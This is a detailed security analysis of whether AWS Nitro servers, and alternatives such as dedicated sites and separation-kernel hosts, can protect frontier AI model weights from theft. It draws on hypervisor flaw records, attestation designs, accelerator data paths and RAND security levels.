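In May 2021, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Hyper-V's virtual network switch. The switch code runs in the Windows root partition, so the flaw could let a guest crash the host or run code on it. On a Nitro server, a card handles the equivalent network traffic.

Xen's record gives less support to the idea that removing devices solves the problem. *Deconstructing Xen* (2017) reports that 144 of the 191 flaws in Xen's security advisories at the time were in the core hypervisor. Removing everything else would have eliminated only 47, or about a quarter. Of the core flaws, 62% let an attacker crash the host, which would interrupt a lab's work but not expose its weights. Another 15% let an attacker gain privileges, and 14% leaked information.

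Several more recent Xen flaws are also in code that a Nitro server still needs. The table sorts the other records along with some 2024 and 2025 entries from Debian's *Information on source package xen*, a public list of known flaws.

| Location of the flaws | Examples | Effect of Nitro's design |
|---|---|---|
| Core isolation code | The 144 core flaws in Xen, and later ones in its instruction emulation and virtual interrupt controller | The job stays on the main processor. On Graviton5, the Isolation Engine takes over part of it |
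| Assignment of real devices to guests | Xen flaws involving PCI devices with shared resources or reserved memory | The job stays, and matters more because guests use the cards' virtual functions directly |
| Device emulation | QEMU's 134 flaws, VENOM, VMware's virtual floppy drive and Hyper-V's network switch | Most of the work moves to the cards |
| Management tools | A Xen flaw in how its tools build a guest's hardware description | Most of the work moves to the Nitro Controller and EC2's control plane |
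| The processor itself | L1TF, and AMD flaws that also appear in Xen's record | The flaw remains, but the hypervisor may have less data to leak |

No single percentage is reliable for Nitro. The QEMU study covers only a device emulator, so every flaw it counts is in code that Nitro leaves out. The Xen study covers a hypervisor structured differently from Nitro's, and it ended before many changes to Xen. It is fair to conclude that Nitro's design removes most of the code responsible for the device-emulation escapes, but not the code responsible for most of Xen's advisories.

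The code on the cards can also have bugs. Because the cards can reach guests' memory, a flaw in their firmware could be as serious as one in QEMU. Moving work to a card helps most if the card's code is simpler than the code it replaced and the IOMMU limits what the card can reach, but outsiders have confirmed neither condition.

The bug records also suggest that AWS should extend its proofs to the Isolation Engine's management of PCI devices and its virtual interrupt controller. Both were still unverified in mid-2026, and Xen has had recent flaws in both areas. The Xen flaws mostly concern x86 processors, while the engine runs on Arm, so AWS may not have made the same mistakes, but the flaws suggest that this code is hard to write correctly.

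### Why Nitro's short public record proves little

Nitro has far fewer published flaws than Xen or QEMU. But its code is closed, like that of Google's device emulator, so the low count is only weak evidence of better security. An outsider can rent a guest and attack the system from inside it, as VUSec did, but this is much slower than searching the code.

AWS can also fix a flaw on all its servers without customers having to do anything. This is good for security, but it removes one of the usual reasons to announce a flaw publicly. Xen's developers have to publish advisories because other organisations run Xen and need to install the patches.

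Even for open projects, the number of recorded flaws depends partly on how people look for and record them. TheServerSide's *Forensic analysis helps close gaps in hypervisor vulnerabilities* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology analysed 83 Xen entries and 20 KVM entries in the national vulnerability database for 2016 and 2017. This does not necessarily mean KVM was four times as safe, because it relies on Linux and QEMU for jobs that Xen performs in other ways, and flaws in those programs may have separate entries.

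L1TF Reloaded is more informative to a customer than years without a published flaw, because researchers with a strong attack spent months trying it on production servers and showed what it did and did not reach. Several tests of this kind, including tests of the cards and of device assignment, would be much better evidence than one. In their Vulnerability Disclosure Report, Hertogh and colleagues credited Amazon and Google for allowing the work and argued that providers with closed security policies put their users at greater risk.

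Keeping its code closed may also protect Nitro less than it seems to. VUSec found the weakness by reading public KVM code, then confirmed that AWS's private version still had it. An attacker could do the same with any KVM flaw that AWS had not removed or patched.

### Bug finding with AI

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search large amounts of code for bugs. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS system that combines language models with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to analyse what a program can do. AWS used the system to find more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects and is applying it to EBS, the service that provides disks for many Nitro servers.

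Brooker distinguishes those 800 bugs from the flaws that attackers typically use to steal data. Many depend on events happening in an unusual order, and they tend to be in code that handles errors and failures. But a hypervisor has a lot of code that is sensitive to the order of events, because many cores may ask it to change guests' memory maps at the same moment. A rare timing error there could become a security flaw if it briefly gave two guests the same page.

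Making flaws easier to find should help small code bases most. Suppose a 10,000-line kernel and a 500,000-line hypervisor each contain one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines, so the kernel has one and the hypervisor has 50. If defenders use AI to find and fix 90% of them, the kernel will have an average of 0.1 flaws left and the hypervisor will have five. Both systems have improved by the same proportion, but an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, and only the kernel is likely to have none.

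Real code is less regular than this, because flaws cluster in difficult parts and developers keep adding new code. The small kernel also depends on programs outside it, such as the drivers and device emulators that seL4 users add.

A large hypervisor can still benefit if its developer searches for bugs first and patches them quickly. Nitro can replace its hypervisor without stopping guests, which helps because a published fix for KVM also shows attackers where to look in systems derived from it. However, AWS has to do most of the searching itself, since outside researchers cannot run their own AI tools on its source code.

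### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

In October 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on processors that encrypt memory. In each attack, someone with access to the server places a small device between the processor and a memory module. The Battering RAM device cost about $50 and defeated protections in AMD's SEV-SNP and in SGX, an older Intel system for protecting individual programs. TEE.fail worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory and extracted keys used to sign attestations, including those for Intel's TDX. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine pass as a genuine confidential one and trick a lab into sending it the keys to the lab's weights. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the threats these features are designed to resist. Memory encryption can therefore keep out an administrator who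 works remotely, but not a technician who can open the server. A lab worried about the fourth attacker needs guarded buildings and tamper detection whether it uses Nitro, a separation kernel or a confidential virtual machine. It should also check that an attestation comes from a particular machine in a building it trusts, because a valid signature may have been made with a stolen key.

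## Where frontier weights run and what the evidence covers there

The proofs, certificates and attacks described so far mostly concern ordinary processors, but frontier models run on accelerators. AWS builds all its current accelerator servers on the Nitro System, so a lab that rents them gets the Nitro Cards, the reduced hypervisor and the ban on staff logins. The lab does not seem to get the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS has announced only for servers with Graviton5 processors. There is even less public evidence about Google's and Microsoft's accelerator servers.

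### The machines that hold frontier models

AWS rents out two main kinds of server for large models, one with its own Trainium chips and one with Nvidia GPUs. It can also directly link the accelerators of several servers into what it calls an UltraServer, so that a model too large for one server can run across all of them. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) describes systems with up to 144 Trainium3 chips.

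AWS's newest Nvidia machines became available on 1 December 2026. According to *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026), the P7-VeraRubin UltraServers suit models with several trillion parameters, and AWS can cluster many of them for the largest frontier models. A smaller type, P7-Rubin, runs models of up to about 1 trillion parameters.

The P7 UltraServers use the seventh-generation Nitro Card, Nitro v7. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* that the card carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the previous generation. The announced improvements are all in speed, so they provide no new evidence about isolation.

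Labs often spread their models across several clouds. By late 2025, Anthropic was using Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs for Claude. OpenAI relied heavily on Microsoft Azure, and in November 2025 it also agreed to rent Nvidia-based UltraServers from AWS. Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs. Every cloud that serves a model needs a full copy of the weights, so a thief can target the cloud with the weakest security.

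The main outside evidence on Google's TPUs is NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute, which considered the hardened TPU platform only as part of a larger architecture. Microsoft's most detailed accounts of Azure's host software cover ordinary processors. AWS publishes more about its accelerator servers, but most of it is specifications and design claims.

### Whether the Isolation Engine runs on accelerator servers

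Saidi writes that the engine is available on all Graviton5-based instances. SecurityBrief Asia reports that AWS introduced it with the C9g and M9g families and later extended it to R9g. All three families are CPU-only.

AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances* lists the host processor for each type of accelerator, and none is a Graviton5. The table shows the types most relevant to frontier models.

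| Instance type | Accelerators | Host processor | Nitro generation | NitroTPM | Can create an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5en | 8 Nvidia H200 | Intel | v5 | Yes | Yes |
| P6-B200 | 8 Nvidia B200 | Intel | v6 | Yes | No |
| P6-B300 | 8 Nvidia B300 | Intel | v6 | Yes | Yes |
| P6e-GB200 | 4 Nvidia B200 | Nvidia Grace | v5 | Yes | Yes |
| Trn2, largest size | 16 Trainium2 | Intel | v5 | Yes | Yes |

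The list omits the P7 and Trainium3 machines, and AWS does not seem to have announced the engine for them either. A lab should therefore assume that the ordinary Nitro Hypervisor controls their stage-2 tables unless AWS confirms otherwise.

Some descriptions could mislead a buyer about where the engine is available. AWS has announced it only for Graviton5, but InfoQ (2026) describes it as part of the sixth-generation Nitro System, and the P6-B200 and P6-B300 types also use Nitro v6 with Intel processors. Wilson's slides describe the engine's white paper as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads", which is also too broad.

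AWS might find it easier to adapt the engine to Grace than to Intel, because Grace and Graviton5 both use the Arm instruction set. It would still have to check that its processor model matches Grace. It would also have to verify the engine's PCI device management, which was unfinished in mid-2026 and which an accelerator server would depend on.

AWS does not offer any of the instance types in the table as bare metal, and none of them supports SEV-SNP, AMD's feature for hiding a guest's memory from the hypervisor. A lab that uses them therefore has to include the unverified Nitro Hypervisor in its trusted computing base.

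### Whether an enclave can use an accelerator

The last column of the table shows which instances can create an enclave, not whether the enclave can use the instance's accelerators. AWS mentions only processor cores and memory when it describes what an enclave isolates.

AWS once planned to connect its enclaves to Nvidia's GB200. MESA's *AWS and NVIDIA extend collaboration to advance generative AI innovation* (2024) describes a server design in which an enclave would obtain the key to the weights from KMS, AWS's key service, and pass it to the GB200 without revealing it to the rest of the customer's instance. An intruder who controlled the instance would then have access only to encrypted weights. AWS does not seem to have announced that customers can use this design.

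By 2025 AWS had taken a different approach, bringing attestation to ordinary instances. William Yap, an AWS product manager, explained why in a talk with a colleague, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Yap said customers wanted accelerators, networking and storage for AI work, and an enclave with all of these would look more and more like an ordinary instance.

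Using an attested GPU instance is practical, but it puts much more software inside the protected area than an enclave does. An enclave can hold one small program, while the instance contains an operating system, drivers and the software that serves the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that treating a whole virtual machine as the trusted environment exposes more code to attack.

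### One model's path from storage to accelerator

Suppose a lab has a model with 4 trillion parameters and uses one byte for each, so the weights take up 4 TB. The eight GPUs in a P6-B300 server have about 2.3 TB of memory between them. The lab therefore needs at least two servers, and the weights pass through six stages:

1. **Storage.** The lab encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a key in KMS. It can put the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage. It should also destroy any unencrypted copies left over from training, because they would be much easier to steal.
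2. **Key release.** Each GPU instance uses attestation to show KMS that it started from the approved image, and receives the data key.
3. **Host memory.** The instance decrypts its share of the weights in the server's main memory. Its operating system, and anyone who controls it, can now read them.
4. **Transfer to the GPUs.** The GPUs copy the weights from main memory over PCIe by DMA. The IOMMU has to stop them, and every other device, from reaching memory that belongs to someone else.
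5. **Accelerator memory.** The GPUs keep the weights in a form they can compute with. Their firmware controls access to this memory, including through debugging functions.
6. **Links between accelerators and servers.** The GPUs exchange intermediate results as they produce each answer. During training, servers may also exchange the weights themselves.

The table lists what the lab trusts at each stage, who gains if that fails, and what evidence supports it.

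| Stage | Component trusted | Attacker who gains if it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | KMS and the lab's AWS administrator accounts | An intruder who takes over an administrator account | AWS's design documents. The accounts are the lab's responsibility |
| Key release | The hypervisor and NitroTPM, which measure the instance, and KMS | An intruder who wants to run altered software, or AWS staff | AWS's design documents. NCC Group's review is older than instance attestation |
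| Host memory | The Nitro Hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and the lab's own operating system | Another customer on the server, AWS staff, or an intruder in the instance | NCC Group's design review for staff access, and VUSec's attack on a CPU-only server. No proof on Intel hosts |
| Transfer to the GPUs | The IOMMU and the software that configures it | Another customer with a device on the server, or a person with physical access | AWS's design documents |
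| Accelerator memory | The accelerator's firmware and drivers | An intruder in the instance, AWS staff, or the next customer if nobody clears the memory | AWS's statement that its staff have no access |
| Links | The Nitro Cards for the network, and the accelerators for their direct links | A person with physical access, or an intruder who controls network equipment | AWS's statement that network traffic has encryption. For the direct links, a stated goal |

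The attack in the first row doesn't involve the hypervisor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that an intruder with the lab's AWS administrator account could find the encrypted file, edit the KMS policy to give themselves permission, and decrypt the weights. AWS designed KMS so that nobody, including its own staff, can retrieve a plaintext key, but this doesn't stop an intruder who has permission to make KMS use the key.

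The lab could prevent the policy edit by running its own key service elsewhere, but that service would be difficult to secure. The lab could also keep the service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. An intruder would then have less time to request the key, and an unexpected request would stand out.

AWS says it encrypts main memory on recent Graviton, AMD and Intel processors, but doesn't mention Nvidia's Grace. This encryption makes it harder to read data from a stolen memory module, but doesn't stop the hypervisor from reading a guest's memory through the processor.

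The transfer to the GPUs is a weaker point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend a trusted environment to an accelerator. Some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, can form their own trusted environment and exchange encrypted data with the processor. The alternative is to attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's trusted environment, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted, and they warn that this method "is not airtight". AWS's specifications list support for NitroTPM and enclaves on each instance type but not whether the GPU's own confidential mode is on, so a lab would have to ask AWS.

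AWS's public example of attested decryption does not cover the accelerator stages, because it runs on a c7i.12xlarge, a CPU-only instance. In the example, AWS encrypts an openly available model and lets only an approved enclave decrypt it.

The last stage depends on which link the data uses. Traffic between Trainium2 servers goes through AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* says all of it is encrypted with no loss of speed. The direct links inside an UltraServer are separate from this adapter. AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* reports that AWS set a goal in 2024 of encrypting every externally accessible link between accelerators, and planned to meet it on Trainium2 and Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of these links out of their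 analysis.

### An intruder who is already beside the weights

Isolation between guests would not stop an intruder who took over the lab's own instance. At 100 gigabits per second, they could send out all 4 TB of weights in just over five minutes.

A separation-kernel layout would put the weights and the network in different partitions. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Tyche, a research system that works this way. Tyche is a small program that runs beneath everything else on the server and uses stage-2 tables and the IOMMU to enforce the boundaries between partitions. Unlike partitions in a traditional separation kernel, Tyche's can create further partitions as the system runs.

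In the example that Ghosn and colleagues give, the server has three partitions:

- The cloud provider's hypervisor manages the server and passes network traffic to the second partition through shared memory.
- A Linux virtual machine receives users' prompts and returns the answers.
- The program that runs the model has its own private memory, and can exchange data only with the Linux virtual machine.

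The Linux machine creates the model's partition by "carving" off some of its own memory, which it can then no longer access. It keeps a small shared region for encrypted weights, prompts and answers. Before sending the key, the model's owner checks a signed report listing the private and shared regions. Running a model this way was only about 2% slower than on ordinary Linux without virtualisation.

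An intruder who took over the Linux machine could send prompts and read answers, but could not access the weights. To reach them, the intruder would need a flaw in the program that runs the model, perhaps one that a malformed prompt could trigger. Exploiting it would give them control of the partition that holds the weights, but they would still have to get 4 TB out through the channel for answers.

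That channel can be narrow because text takes up little space. A server that sends 1,000 users 100 tokens (fragments of words) per second each, at four bytes per token, needs only 400 kilobytes per second. If the lab capped the channel at that rate, sending 4 TB of weights would take about 116 days. The cap has to apply to the lab's whole system, because an intruder who controlled 100 such servers could send a different part from each and finish in just over a day. Compressing the weights would make the theft faster.

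A checker on the channel, like Rushby's censor, could reject anything that did not look like an answer. It would have difficulty recognising weights hidden in ordinary-looking text, so the cap would still matter. The lab would also have to put the accelerator and its driver in the same partition as the weights. The driver could be large and full of flaws without exposing the weights directly, as long as the separation kernel and the IOMMU confined it.

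Tyche is a prototype. Ghosn and colleagues assume the hardware works correctly, exclude physical attacks, and do not fully address side channels. Their example shows that the layout is possible and can be fast, but not that a particular kernel is ready to protect a frontier model.

A lab can build a rougher version on AWS today with two separate servers, running the network-facing software on a Graviton5 instance and the model on an attested GPU instance with no route to the internet. The Nitro Cards would enforce the firewall rules between them. An intruder with the lab's administrator account could change those rules, so the lab should also build a firewall into the attested image. Changing that firewall would change the image's measurements, and KMS would then not release the key. But the verified isolation would protect only the Graviton5 instance, which doesn't hold the weights.

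### What the highest security levels ask for

RAND's 2024 report on weight theft defines five security levels by the attackers a lab should be able to resist. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and SL3 criminal groups and insiders. SL4 covers the usual operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

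Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that, for SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. It sets three main requirements for the trusted environment:

- **Protection against physical attack.** RAND wants this in the environment itself, while AWS relies mainly on guarded buildings.
- **Keys that the environment generates and keeps.** Standard use of KMS does not satisfy this, because the key stays in a separate service. The lab could run a key service in an enclave, but an enclave has no permanent storage and would lose its keys when it stopped.
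- **Code that the lab has specified, audited and signed in advance.** An attested image can confirm that the approved code started. The lab has to audit it and make sure that it uses the weights only to run the model.

The first two requirements are harder for Nitro to meet than the third. All three concern the environment that holds the weights, so a proof about the hypervisor would help but would not be enough to satisfy any of them.

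For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the lab might have no direct access to the weights from the start of training. This would be difficult today because researchers regularly inspect and modify models. The lab would have to train the model inside a trusted environment, or at least destroy every unprotected copy afterwards.

Newer proposals for the highest level, such as the SL5 draft's bandwidth cap and the one-way links in RAND's 2026 study, focus more on the building and the network. A physical bandwidth cap is attractive because it shrinks the trusted computing base. If it works, a thief would still need a long time to get the weights out even if the hypervisor, the operating system and the model software all failed.

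Neither a current Nitro server nor a certified separation kernel provides all of this. A separation kernel could enforce the partitions but not the physical protections.

### The case for Nitro as a middle path

The main practical argument for Nitro is that it already works at the scale labs need. Amazon says all its Nvidia and Trainium instances run on the Nitro System, and Buck reports that AWS and Nvidia plan to add 2 million GPUs in 2027 and 2028. None of the separation-kernel certificates lists an accelerator, so a lab that required a certified kernel today would have nowhere to run its model.

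Nitro also prevents AWS staff from logging in, and AWS says its staff cannot access data that customers send to a GPU or other accelerator. This goes further than the usual promise about main memory. AWS's contractual commitment on customers' content should also apply to instances with accelerators.

The missing proof may also matter less to a lab that has a server to itself, because the Isolation Engine mainly protects customers from one another. AWS's specifications list the P6-B200 and P6-B300 in only one size, with eight GPUs, so a customer who rents either type probably gets the whole server. For that customer, a proof of isolation between customers would be useful mostly as a second layer of protection against AWS staff and flaws in the hypervisor.

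### The case against

The evidence that makes Nitro more credible than other cloud hypervisors mostly covers CPU-only servers. The proofs concern Graviton5, VUSec attacked a C5 server, and NCC Group finished its review before the P6, P7 and Trainium3 machines existed. A lab can reasonably expect AWS to use similar methods on all its servers, but it would be inferring this from AWS's habits, without direct evidence about the machines that hold the weights.

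Accelerators also add a lot of hardware and software that the lab has to trust, including the GPU's firmware, driver, debugging functions and links to other GPUs. On AWS's Nvidia servers, Nvidia designs much of this. Nitro can limit which parts of main memory a GPU can access, but it has less control over what happens inside the GPU, where the weights are most of the time.

The hardware changes faster than outsiders review it. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes a system that pairs Trainium3 with a second chip, which has very fast memory and takes over generating answers. AWS has released the system in limited preview, and the second chip gives reviewers another component to examine. Haranas reports that AWS expects Trainium4 UltraServers in the second half of 2027, which may be before anyone outside AWS has assessed Trainium3.

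Renting whole servers also weakens the case for Nitro as a middle path between an ordinary hypervisor and a separation kernel. A lab that rents the entire server shares it with no other customers, so a less careful hypervisor would give it much of the same protection. Nitro's main remaining advantage is that it keeps out AWS staff. That is valuable, but the evidence for it is a contract, AWS's documents and a design review, whereas the evidence for a separation kernel includes source-code analysis and penetration testing.

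A lab choosing a cloud this year has good reasons to prefer Nitro to other available products, because its servers have no logins for AWS staff and its GPU instances support attestation. Those reasons do not establish that a Nitro server would resist an attack by a capable state.

### Whole servers, a dedicated site or a separation kernel

A lab that wants more isolation has three main options, and they protect against different attackers.

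| | Whole servers in a public cloud | A dedicated site | A separation-kernel host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Available now | Available now, but slow to build | Research prototypes, and certified kernels without accelerators |
| Main costs | Little extra if the lab already needs all the accelerators | Buildings, guards, vetted staff and equipment that other customers can't share | Integrating accelerators, evaluation, and maintenance after each hardware change |
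| Attacker it helps most against | Another customer | A person with physical access, and the provider's wider staff | An intruder in the network-facing software |
| Main weakness | The lab shares a building and a control plane with other customers | An intruder in the lab's own software can still reach the weights | It needs a secure building as well |

**Whole-server rental** is the cheapest step for a frontier lab, because a large model fills the server anyway. AWS charges nothing extra for enclaves. However, AWS Dedicated Hosts, the service that guarantees a server to one customer, does not support the P5, P6 or Trn2 types. The lab has to rely on renting an instance size that fills the server, and should ask AWS to confirm in writing that nobody else can use any remaining capacity.

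Moving to the verified processor is also cheap for work that doesn't need an accelerator, such as checking requests or managing keys. InfoQ cites an analysis that found M9g instances, which have the Isolation Engine, cost 9% more than the earlier M8g instances. The increase also covers a faster processor, so the isolation itself may cost less than that.

**A dedicated site** is a much larger commitment. Amazon (2025) introduced AI Factories, which place AWS's AI systems in a customer's own data centre. Amazon reports that AWS and Nvidia also plan government AI factories with 100,000 GPUs for information classified at Impact Level 6 and above. AWS claims the service speeds up projects that would normally take years (SiliconANGLE, 2025). AWS does not give a price in these announcements.

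The lab would control who enters the building, which it can't do in AWS's public regions. But it would take on work that AWS normally does and lose any contractual commitment that depends on AWS controlling physical access, so a lab with poor guards could be worse off than in an ordinary AWS building.

**A separation-kernel host** would address the problem of an intruder in the lab's own system, which the other two options leave largely unsolved. The slowdown could be small, judging by Tyche's 2%, but nobody seems to have published what it would cost to develop and evaluate such a host for a modern accelerator server. seL4's verified configurations use one processor core and do not cover the IOMMU. A P6-B300 instance has 96 cores, eight GPUs and 17 network cards, all of which the kernel would have to manage or confine.

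Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, report that Amazon will begin selling Trainium3 outside AWS in 2027. A lab that owned the servers might be able to choose its own hypervisor or separation kernel, which it cannot do on a rented Trn2 instance. But it would lose AWS's operational experience and barriers against staff access unless it rebuilt them.

A lab could combine the options in stages. It could begin with whole servers and a strict split between network-facing and weight-handling machines, then move the weight-handling machines to a dedicated site. It could add a separation kernel later, first on the small machine that checks outgoing traffic. That machine needs no accelerator, so existing kernels are much closer to being ready for it than for the servers that run the model.
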